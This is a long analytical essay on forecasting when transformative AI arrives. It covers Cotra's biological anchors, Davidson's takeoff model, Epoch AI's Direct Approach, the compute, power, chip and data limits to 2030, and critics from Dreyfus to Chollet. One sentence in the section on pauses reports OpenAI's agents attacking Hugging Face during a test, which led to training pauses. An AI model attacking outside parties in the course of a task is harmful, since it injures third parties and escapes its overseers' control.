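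In a simple version of the feedback, researchers hand over a share of their tasks to AI and spend their time on the rest. If AI does a fifth of the work at negligible cost, each researcher completes 1.25 times as many tasks. The factor rises to 2 if AI does half the work, and to 10 if it does nine tenths. More research means better algorithms and chips, which raise effective compute, so AI can take over more of the work. Davidson also expected investment to surge once companies saw how much money was at stake.

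Most of the acceleration therefore comes near the end. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and less than another year to become clearly superhuman. Adding the feedback brought the median forward by about ten years, to the early 2040s.

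Davidson's model still needs a value for R, and he had no better source for it than Cotra's anchors. The model also treats automation as a single percentage that rises smoothly with effective compute. If AI can do 95 per cent of a researcher's tasks but nobody can automate the last 5 per cent, the final acceleration does not happen.

### The Direct Approach

Researchers at Epoch AI tried to replace the anchors with a scaling law. They imagined a judge who reads a text token by token and tries to tell whether an expert or a model wrote it. A model that predicts text perfectly could fool any judge forever. The worse a model's predictions are, the less text a judge needs to read to be confident. If a model can write whole scientific papers that a judge cannot tell from real ones, it can presumably do much of the intellectual work behind them.

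The Chinchilla formula connects this test to compute. E is the lowest loss any predictor can reach, and the amount by which a model's loss exceeds E is the average evidence each token gives an ideal judge. If that amount is 0.005, being 90 per cent sure, or reaching odds of nine to one, takes ln 9, or 2.2, units of evidence, which is about 440 tokens. People need more tokens than an ideal judge, and the median guess in a poll of Epoch AI's staff was 53 times as many. A human judge would then need about 23,000 tokens, the length of four typical papers. With the constants Epoch AI used, bringing the loss within 0.005 of E takes about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

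Epoch AI regards such a figure as a soft upper bound, because there may be ways to do science that take less compute than imitating an expert's writing token by token. It therefore moved its estimates two sevenths of the way, on a logarithmic scale, towards 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute used in the largest training run of the time. In this example, that lowers the requirement to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Combined with Epoch AI's projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, the method gave a median of 2029, with a 10 per cent chance by 2025 and a 90 per cent chance by 2084. Epoch AI said this was not its overall view. The calculation no longer involves the brain, but it is still uncertain. The example extends a formula ten orders of magnitude beyond the training runs it was fitted to, which used up to about 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody had measured how quickly people can recognise a very good model's writing,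 and the figure of two sevenths is also a judgement.

### Checking the inputs

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), used the comparison to grade Cotra's forecast as well. Physical compute was growing 3.6 times a year and algorithmic progress added a factor of 3, so effective compute was growing about 10.7 times a year. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6 times a year in total. This looks like a slip, because 3.6 is his figure for physical compute alone. Cotra's inputs multiply to about 2.5, which is also Crox's figure for Davidson's model, so both underestimated growth by more than Alexander says.

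The size of the error also depends on the years considered. Cotra expected spending to rise rapidly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. Her forecast of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest training run of 2025 was close to the figure for Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶. Almost all of her error up to that point was in algorithmic progress. She had allowed for a fourfold gain in efficiency over those five years, while tripling every year gives a 243-fold gain.

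Cotra said at the time that she had spent less effort on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, in which efficiency doubled every 16 months. She lengthened the doubling time to two to three years because image-recognition researchers had a clear benchmark to work towards, whereas nobody could optimise a transformative model directly.

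| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Growth in physical compute per year after 2025 | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (Cotra) | 1.9 times until spending reaches its limit (Cotra) | 2045 |
| 1.7 times (Hernandez and Brown) | 1.9 times | 2038 |
| 3 times (Epoch AI) | 1.9 times | 2032 |
| 3 times (Epoch AI) | 3.6 times (Epoch AI) | 2030 |

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone brings the date forward by 13 years, and also correcting the growth in physical compute brings it forward by only two more. This supports Alexander's claim that one wrong input caused most of the error. But the corrected rate of algorithmic progress is also doubtful. With the 2.1-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, the date in the last row becomes 2032.

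Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. In Crox's calculation, the new growth rates alone moved the forecast for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He based this on his estimate that the best systems of late 2024, with an effective compute of about 10²⁷ FLOP, could automate 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research, and on Davidson's assumptions about how automation grows with compute. The two changes together gave late 2028. After allowing for a slowdown in investment and comparing several scenarios, he settled on an average of 2030, with 2026 as the aggressive case and 2035 as the conservative one.

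About half of the change came from better measurements and the other half from a judgement about what existing AI could do. Crox admitted that the 2.5 per cent figure was hard to support with data and thought anything from 1 to 10 per cent was reasonable. It is hard to measure because a program that helps with many tasks may still complete very few of them alone.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky had rejected the whole approach in 2021. He thought a brain and a computer program use computation so differently that the amount one needs reveals nothing about the amount the other needs. He compared the anchors to noticing that a brain runs on 20 watts and concluding that strong AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argued that the compute required depends on how much the designers understand. They might have to repeat evolution if they understand very little,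 or need less compute than a brain uses if they understand a great deal. A forecaster who knows only how much compute a brain uses can't tell where between these extremes the first success will fall.

So far, the evidence supports him on the anchors. The literal lifetime figure, the only one anyone has been able to check, was too low by a factor of at least 500, and the others can't be confirmed until somebody builds strong AI. The method is also very flexible. Soon after Cotra published her spreadsheet, one forecaster changed the inputs to the ones he believed and got a median of about 2030. Critics argue that if the same spreadsheet can give 2030 or 2050, its output is mostly the user's opinion.

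This goes a little too far, because Cotra's spreadsheet showed which inputs the answer depended on, and people could then measure some of them. Disagreement about the growth of compute has narrowed a great deal since 2020, but disagreement about R, the input the anchors were supposed to provide, has not.

Yudkowsky also argued that new methods would make the calculation obsolete. If the existing approach would succeed only in the 2050s, thousands of researchers would have decades to find a better one, so strong AI should arrive sooner. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late but wrong about the reason, because the acceleration came from existing methods improving faster than Cotra had assumed. Yudkowsky's forecast is hard to grade because he declined to name a year. Strong AI hasn't arrived, so 2050 could still turn out to be too early.

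People disagree about whether a new method has appeared. Critics replying to Alexander on the discussion site LessWrong point to models that reason at length before answering. Each generation of OpenAI's models had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 used only a few times as much as GPT-4 and was still much better. Cotra's forecast depends on the link between training compute and ability, so the critics count this as the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted. Alexander calls it a kink in the trend, too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. Other readers agreed with him, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring people.

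The definition of algorithmic progress does not settle whether training in long reasoning counts as a gain in efficiency. Some estimates count it, but by that standard almost any invention would count, including one that replaced language models altogether, and no discovery could show that the framework had failed. Forecasters probably could not have predicted GPT-5's abilities from its training compute and the earlier rate of algorithmic progress, which is a fairer test of the framework.

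### Nostalgebraist and Hobbhahn

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended mostly on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper, even an absurdly large requirement eventually becomes affordable. Alexander replied that every forecast makes some assumptions, and that the world seems on course to reach strong AI before Moore's law matters.

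Both are right, but about different inputs. If Moore's law stops lowering the price of computing in 2025 and Cotra's other published inputs stay the same, the medium-horizon anchor's date moves from 2045 to the 2060s. With Epoch AI's growth rates, the same change delays the date by only about a year, because most of the growth comes from spending and better algorithms. Nostalgebraist's more important criticism turned out to be a passing remark that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image recognition.

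Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used probability distributions for the compute requirement but single numbers for the speed of progress. He thought this made the model overconfident, and he expected faster algorithmic progress than she did. His criticism has held up best. Varying the rate of algorithmic progress between 1.3 and 3 moves the medium-horizon date by 13 years, and a model that allowed for that range would have given the early 2030s a much higher probability than Cotra's did.

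### Can the anchors cancel out?

Alexander defends the anchors by arguing that the very high and very low ones offset each other, and that the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, gives nearly the same median by itself. This roughly matches the arithmetic above, which gives 2045 for that anchor and 2052 for the whole model.

The LessWrong rejoinder compares this to an economist who predicts 2.5 per cent growth but also gives a 10 per cent chance each to the Second Coming and to aliens arriving with their technology. The two extremes may cancel out, but they are a reason to distrust the economist's other numbers. The rejoinder's main example is the evolution anchor, in which nematodes account for more than nine tenths of the computation. These are tiny worms whose nervous systems had little to do with how humans became intelligent.

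Averaging helps when several estimates of the same quantity contain independent errors. If five factors in a calculation are each wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, the result is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. But Cotra's anchors are rival theories, and at most one of them can be right. If the true requirement is 10²⁸ FLOP, a median of 10³⁵ is wrong by seven orders of magnitude, even if the anchors are spread evenly around it. The spread of dates therefore represented the uncertainty better than the median did, and readers who remembered only "2050" lost most of the information. Karnofsky made a similar point in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published on Cold Takes. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but valued the method for setting limits on the date.

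Alexander also believes that experience has ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can now do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being a strong AI. This confuses two meanings of "horizon". METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, while Cotra's is how long a model must wait for feedback during training. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, which gives them feedback at every step, yet they can complete tasks that take people hours. If anything, this suggests that short-horizon training is more effective than Cotra feared. Nobody has tested the anchor yet, since its median of 10³² FLOP is still about a thousand times Grok 4's effective compute.

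### What forecasters use now

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, Epoch AI's model GATE also uses the method of setting the requirement that Davidson borrowed from Cotra. The newest forecasts have mostly replaced brain-based estimates with measurements of AI systems, such as Crox's estimate of how much AI research existing systems can do and METR's time horizons.

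According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures team guessed that AI would start to improve itself seriously once its time horizon reached between a few weeks and a few months. METR's last measurement, in March 2026, was at least 16 hours. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon must double about 3.4 times to reach a working month (about 167 hours) and 5 times to reach three months. If it doubles every four months, it would reach one month in May 2027 and three months in November 2027. At the slower rate of one doubling every 196 days, it would reach them in January and November 2028.

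These dates are closer together than those from the anchors, but they depend on a threshold that, like R, is a guess. A horizon on METR's software tasks also may not match the same length of time in real research. The calculation gives a date for rapid self-improvement rather than for strong AI, which would have to follow from it.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also starts from the growth of compute, which it calls the key to AI progress, but it forecasts what AI will be able to do by 2030. It predicts that the digital parts of scientific research will advance more than the physical parts. Forecasts for a fixed year are easier to check because they can be tested that year, even if strong AI has not arrived.

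The compute-based forecasts differ in their targets as well as their methods, so the dates below are only roughly comparable.

| Forecast | Where the requirement comes from | Central date | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model, 2020 | biological anchors | 2052 | 2031 to after 2100 |
| Cotra's own view, 2022 | the model and her judgement | 2040 | 2026 to 2077 |
| Davidson, 2023 | anchors, with AI speeding up research | 2040 to 2043 | not given here |
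| Direct Approach, 2023 | scaling law | 2029 | 2025 to 2084 |
| Crox, 2025 | automation by existing AI | 2030 | 2026 to 2035 |

The ranges for Cotra and the Direct Approach run from a 10 per cent to a 90 per cent chance, while Crox's range covers his scenarios. Forecasts that don't start from compute have differed even more. In a 2023 comparison, Epoch AI listed an 11 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2050 from a model based on how often ambitious research programmes succeed, and a 63 per cent chance from users of the forecasting site Metaculus.

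Alexander found that by 2026 most of the discussion centered on dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and that later dates came mainly from people who expected current methods to fail. Even forecasters who expect those methods to work keep revising their dates, sometimes earlier and sometimes later. One contributor to the AI Futures forecasts moved his median from 2032 to 2031 in April 2025 because new models of progress gave earlier dates, then to 2033 in July after the team corrected its calculations.

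## How long the growth can continue

Cotra, Davidson and Crox all assumed that compute would keep growing for years, even if spending eventually slowed. But developers could run short of electricity, chips or training data before they run short of money.

### CSET's warning in 2022

In *AI and Compute* (2022), Lohn and Musser of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asked what would happen if OpenAI's trend, a doubling every 3.4 months, continued. They based their cost estimates on the price Google charged to rent its AI chips. By May 2023, the largest training run would cost about $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson. By June 2026, it would cost more than annual US GDP. If the price of computing halved every two years, that date would move only to May 2027. Chips would run out sooner, because by the end of 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in the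 world's cloud data centres for three years. The executive summary calls it "almost certain" that the past decade's rate of growth could not continue.

The trend did not continue. If it had, a training run in July 2025 would have taken about 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 900 times as much as Grok 4. Lohn and Musser had also noted that the slowdown might already have begun, since GPT-3 fell well below the trend line.

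They were less successful at predicting what would follow. They expected progress to rely more on better algorithms and specialised applications, and advised governments to train researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on computing power. Yet according to Epoch AI, training compute for leading language models kept growing about fivefold a year, and companies kept paying for it. Epoch AI's later measurements put growth since 2010 at only 4 to 5 times a year. By that measure, the decade's growth continued, and only OpenAI's unusually steep trend ended.

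### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI concluded that power companies, chipmakers and other suppliers could probably support a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade. That is 400 times Grok 4's training compute, and enough for training compute to keep growing fourfold a year. The table gives Epoch AI's estimated range for each constraint.

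| Constraint | What one training run might have by 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between chips | set by the speed of messages | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

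Epoch AI expected power to be the tightest limit. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B trained on 16,000 H100 chips, which needed 27 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. The run would then need about 200 times the power (5,000 divided by 24), or 6 gigawatts, which is nearly the capacity of the largest American power station, the Grand Coulee Dam. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, instead extrapolated the growth in power demand and arrived at about 10 gigawatts.

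A company can split a training run between several sites, because the sites only need to exchange results once per batch of text. The power plants are also affordable. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 power would cost about 40 per cent as much as the chips. The difficulty is the delay in connecting plants to the grid. A gas plant takes less than two years to build, but a new transmission line takes about ten, and new plants were waiting around five years for a grid connection. Developers can avoid part of this delay by generating power off the grid.

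AI developers have so far found power quickly. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, one of the largest, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of capacity. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it could do about 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in nine months. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, about three years after New Carlisle reached its present size, a single site could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in nine months.

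### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs several stacks of fast memory beside its processor, and chipmakers use special equipment to join them in one package. In 2024 Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year, limited by packaging and memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* later confirmed that packaging and memory, not processors, were the bottlenecks in 2025.

The total computing power of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If each year's chips are about 1.4 times as fast as the last, the number of chips is growing by almost 80 per cent a year, near the top of the range that Epoch AI expected. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Google chips shipped through its supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

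The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world's total AI computing power above 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. Epoch AI's training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million. If the total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach nearly 700 million by January 2030, and the run would use about 3 per cent of it, close to the 2.5 per cent that the largest runs used in 2025. If growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, the run would use about a quarter of the total.

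### Training data

The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, while the indexed web had about 500 trillion with duplicates removed. By the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 500 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 25 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion operations, or 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Web text would therefore run out before a developer reached 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, unless the developer used some of it more than once. Developers who train smaller models on more text than the rule recommends would run out at a lower amount of compute.

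Epoch AI thought images and video might triple the supply of data. Tripling the data would allow about ten times as much training compute, because the model can grow along with the data. Nobody knows whether training on video would improve a model's reasoning as much as training on more text would.

A model can also produce its own training data, as AlphaZero did by playing games. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives the example of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which generated trillions of tokens of practice from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers. Developers can therefore use more compute to make up for a shortage of data. But, like repeated sampling, this method works best where a computer can check the results. If nobody can filter out the errors, training on a model's own output can make the next model worse.

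### Moving data between chips

More chips don't help if they spend their time waiting for each other. In each step of training, the chips process a batch of text and then adjust the model together. The layers of the model must work one after another, forwards and then backwards, and the chips have to exchange messages at each layer. A larger model needs more text and therefore more steps, so if the run has a fixed length, each step must take less time. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* expresses the resulting limit on the number of parameters, N, as

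N ≤ t × B / (80 × L × d)

Here t is the length of the run, B is the number of tokens in a batch, L is the number of layers and d is the delay for each message. The factor of 80 is 20 tokens per parameter times four exchanges per layer. For a three-month run with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, N is about 400 trillion parameters, and training takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Adding chips cannot raise this limit. A nine-month run could train a model with three times as many parameters, using nine times as much compute.

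Well before that point, chips would spend more time moving data than calculating. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates that three-month training runs on the hardware of the time would become less efficient beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, runs would reach that size in late 2027. Larger runs would still be possible, but each additional chip would contribute less.

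Larger batches are the most promising solution, because they reduce the number of training steps. Beyond some size they bring little further benefit, and researchers don't know exactly what that size is for very large models. One 2024 study found that the useful batch size grows faster with the amount of data than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had assumed. Using the study's formula, the two calculated that training would stay efficient up to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If the study is right, the limit is more than a hundred times higher than 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which then looks more like an engineering problem than a barrier.

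### Money

Lohn and Musser calculated that the Apollo programme's yearly budget, scaled to today's economy, would be about $450 billion. The largest cloud companies now spend more than that. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports $156.1 billion of capital spending in the first quarter of 2026, on course for $770 billion in the year and over $1 trillion in 2027. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry still wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Part of the money goes to leases and power contracts for later years.

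Spending cannot grow like this for much longer without outside money. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five largest spenders' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. If spending rises 70 per cent a year from $770 billion, it will reach $6.4 trillion in 2030, nearly a third of American GDP in 2020.

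A single training run needs much less than this. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware for the largest run of 2030 will cost about $200 billion. Leading AI companies' revenues had been growing two- to threefold a year and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if that continued. Investors would then have a reason to pay for the hardware, although they have to decide before the revenue arrives.

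Leading developers can also take a larger share of existing chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their combined share was 25 per cent, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's total grows 2.6-fold, they would be using all the world's AI compute after 3.2 years. Their growth would have to slow to the rate of chip production well before then. Epoch AI thinks speeding up production would take dramatic economic changes.

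### The economic limit on run length

A developer who starts training later can use better chips and algorithms, so a very long run risks being out of date when it finishes. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and the compute a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. Together, these make a dollar's worth of training 4.05 times as effective each year. If a model has to be ready by a fixed date, a run of T years has effective compute proportional to T × 4.05^(−T), which is greatest when T is 1 / ln 4.05, or 0.715 years. A longer run would have to start earlier, with worse chips and algorithms, and the extra training time wouldn't make up for the difference.

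That puts the limit on the length of a training run at 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's median estimate (range 6 to 14 months). Training runs have been getting 1.4 times as long each year and would reach this limit in about May 2027, though it could happen anytime from August 2025 to September 2029.

If training runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. If this happened in May 2027, the first run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would come in the autumn of 2029 instead of the spring. The delay is short because run length contributes much less to growth than spending does. Developers could also make up for the lost growth by buying more chips.

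### Construction times

Epoch AI's Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in September 2025 that waiting for construction would slow the growth of compute, even if no resource ran out. A developer can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build. Investments of around $300 billion may require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about a year to the wait.

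Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They prefer to pay for a smaller one, see what the resulting models earn and then decide on the next. The longer each expansion takes to build, the longer they wait to see those earnings. Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but they thought longer waits would delay this to about 2035.

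The five-year delay is a rough estimate. Getting from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so a delay of one year for each would add up to less than two years. The rest of the five years comes from waits that accumulate from step to step. Near the end of their article, Edelman and Ho seem to treat eight months per tenfold increase, instead of a year, as the central estimate. Builders can sometimes work much faster. For example, xAI finished the first part of Colossus in 122 days.

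Edelman and Ho's argument is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is feasible by 2030. That estimate concerned what suppliers could deliver if somebody ordered in time, while Edelman and Ho doubted that anyone would order so much so early. They also expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because developers could devote more of their compute to training.

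The 2026 data don't show the slowdown yet. Capital spending in the first quarter was within 1 per cent of what Epoch AI had projected in February, and the largest sites are still growing quickly. But companies decided on much of this construction a year or more earlier, and *AI in 2030* found that existing spending plans supported the trend until about 2028. A slowdown caused by longer waits would probably appear after that.

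### Pauses

*AI in 2030* named investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend. In 2026 developers also slowed down for safety reasons. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, it said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

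Such pauses don't stop chip factories or construction sites. After a short pause, a developer may have more chips than before and can start a larger run, so the long-term trend need not change. A pause with no fixed end could slow growth more if investors stopped paying for machines that companies weren't allowed to use or chose not to use.

### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizons. Their model has two equations:

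Y = F(A × C) and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is an unknown function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ describes how strongly research responds to more experiments, and a positive β means that each further percentage gain in efficiency is harder to find.

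The first equation implies that the horizon's growth rate is s × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A), where s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can only be steady if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so A must grow λ/β times as fast as E. If developers also divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, then

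growth rate of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates in the years up to 2025. If λ/β is also constant, s must have been constant too, which requires F to be a power law. As long as this continues, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues' estimates of 0.454 for s and 0.95 for λ/β imply that ten times the compute, shared between training and experiments, eventually makes the horizon about 7.7 times as long.

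One test of whether s is constant used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in training compute but were built with nearly the same methods. If s is constant, plotting their time horizons against training compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope. A single slope accounted for 90.6 per cent of the variation within the groups of results (R² = 0.906), and for 94.9 per cent after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its compute.

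The fit is good, but the evidence is limited. Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks, and they measured Llama's less carefully than METR usually does. The lines also flatten slightly at the top. If the curve allows for this flattening, a slowdown delays one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, which stay close to the earlier trend until about 2028 and then grow more slowly. In this forecast, AI systems can complete one-month tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the earlier trend continued. The slowdown delays 80 per cent reliability on these tasks by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

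The model assumes that only compute limits research on algorithms, so adding researchers, or AI systems that do their work, would not speed it up. AI could therefore speed up its own development only by using more compute. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which human labour matters. In that version, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth rate of compute lowers the growth rate of horizons by about 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the original model.

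AI systems that do research could change this result much more, because their numbers could grow faster than a company can hire people. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, total research labour in the version with labour would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to keep horizons on trend. Companies could not hire people that fast, but they might be able to run that many copies of a capable model. Even this would help only if extra labour can replace experiments, because otherwise most of the additional experiments would have to wait for chips.

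METR's newer measurements make 2033 look too late for one-month tasks. Even its slower trend reaches them in January 2028, about when OpenAI's projected spending starts to slow. The faster growth since 2024 also casts doubt on the premise that horizons grow at a constant rate. If the model is otherwise right, a slowdown after 2028 would mainly delay tasks that take people several months or years.

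## Whether general intelligence needs ideas that computing power does not supply

More compute will not produce general intelligence unless somebody knows how to use it. The argument from computing power therefore assumes, as its third premise, that suitable methods will exist by the time somebody can afford R. In 1976, McCarthy doubted this, and later critics gave more specific reasons. The best available evidence comes from the ARC-AGI benchmarks, a series of tests whose designers tried to make them hard to pass by brute force.

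### Dreyfus's first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI in the 1960s, thought researchers kept mistaking an early success for the first step on a continuous path to intelligence. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) called this the first step fallacy, a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, and compared it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by carrying on. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, for example, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

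Dreyfus's opponents thought his own predictions were no better. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, made fun of his argument that a digital computer couldn't be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since played ping-pong against people.

Hubert Dreyfus was right that early success doesn't guarantee later success, but that point doesn't show there is an obstacle ahead. A critic has to say what the obstacle is, as Dreyfus did for symbolic AI, the programs that follow explicit rules. He argued that people's practical know-how can't be written down as rules. He and his brother Stuart described a rival school that relied on statistics and took the brain as its model. Today's language models descend from that school and learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rules down. Dreyfus's diagnosis of symbolic AI has held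 up well, but it gives much less reason to doubt language models.

### Allen's complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves published an article disputing Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen argued that the software for human-level AI could come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. He said that understanding the brain by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively. He expected it to slow down instead, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more complicated the next part turns out to be. He called this the complexity brake and thought it would slow AI research too, so it would affect any of these methods.

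Kurzweil's main answer to Allen, in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), was that the brain's design has to fit in the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression. The brain's trillions of connections must therefore come from a much shorter set of instructions, with much repetition. He also pointed to software that had improved faster than hardware. A planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Better algorithms made solving it 43,000 times faster, and better processors made it another 1,000 times faster.

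The genome argument limits how long the instructions are, but not how hard they are to find. Fifty million bytes is 400 million bits, and there are far too many programs of that length to try them all. The planning example is better evidence, although it concerns a precisely defined problem whose answers a computer can check.

Brain science has gone much as Allen expected. Researchers mapped the wiring of a 302-neuron worm in 1986 but still can't reproduce its behaviour. AI developers, however, took the third route and built language models without a theory of the brain. The complexity brake does affect their research, since each further gain in efficiency tends to be harder to find, and they have kept progress going by rapidly adding people and compute. Allen's argument is therefore a good reason to expect slower progress when those inputs grow more slowly, but it doesn't show that any particular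 idea is missing.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the first ARC-AGI test in 2019, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. He argues that this is different from skill, since a developer can produce almost any skill in a machine with enough training data or built-in knowledge. AlphaGo Zero, for example, became superhuman at Go by playing about five million games, more than a person could play in dozens of lifetimes, and it couldn't play anything else.

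If François Chollet is right, a developer could keep adding skills by using more compute and never reach general intelligence. In 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models were a dead end for reaching it. Afifi-Sabet reports in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* that he added that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing money away from other approaches.

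Each task in Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule has changed them. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so memorised answers are little help. For several years the results supported Chollet. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024, although GPT-4 had already used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3. But in December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, scored 75 per cent at $200 per task. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the same score a year later for $0.49 per task, about 400 times less.

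### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-1 was partly vulnerable to brute-force search. Icecuber, the program that won the 2020 contest, tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the second test, reports that Icecuber scored 17.0 per cent on the old puzzles but only 1.6 per cent on the new ones. The new test therefore resisted this kind of search. The best language models scored only 3.0 per cent on it, and the paper treats any score below 5 per cent as noise.

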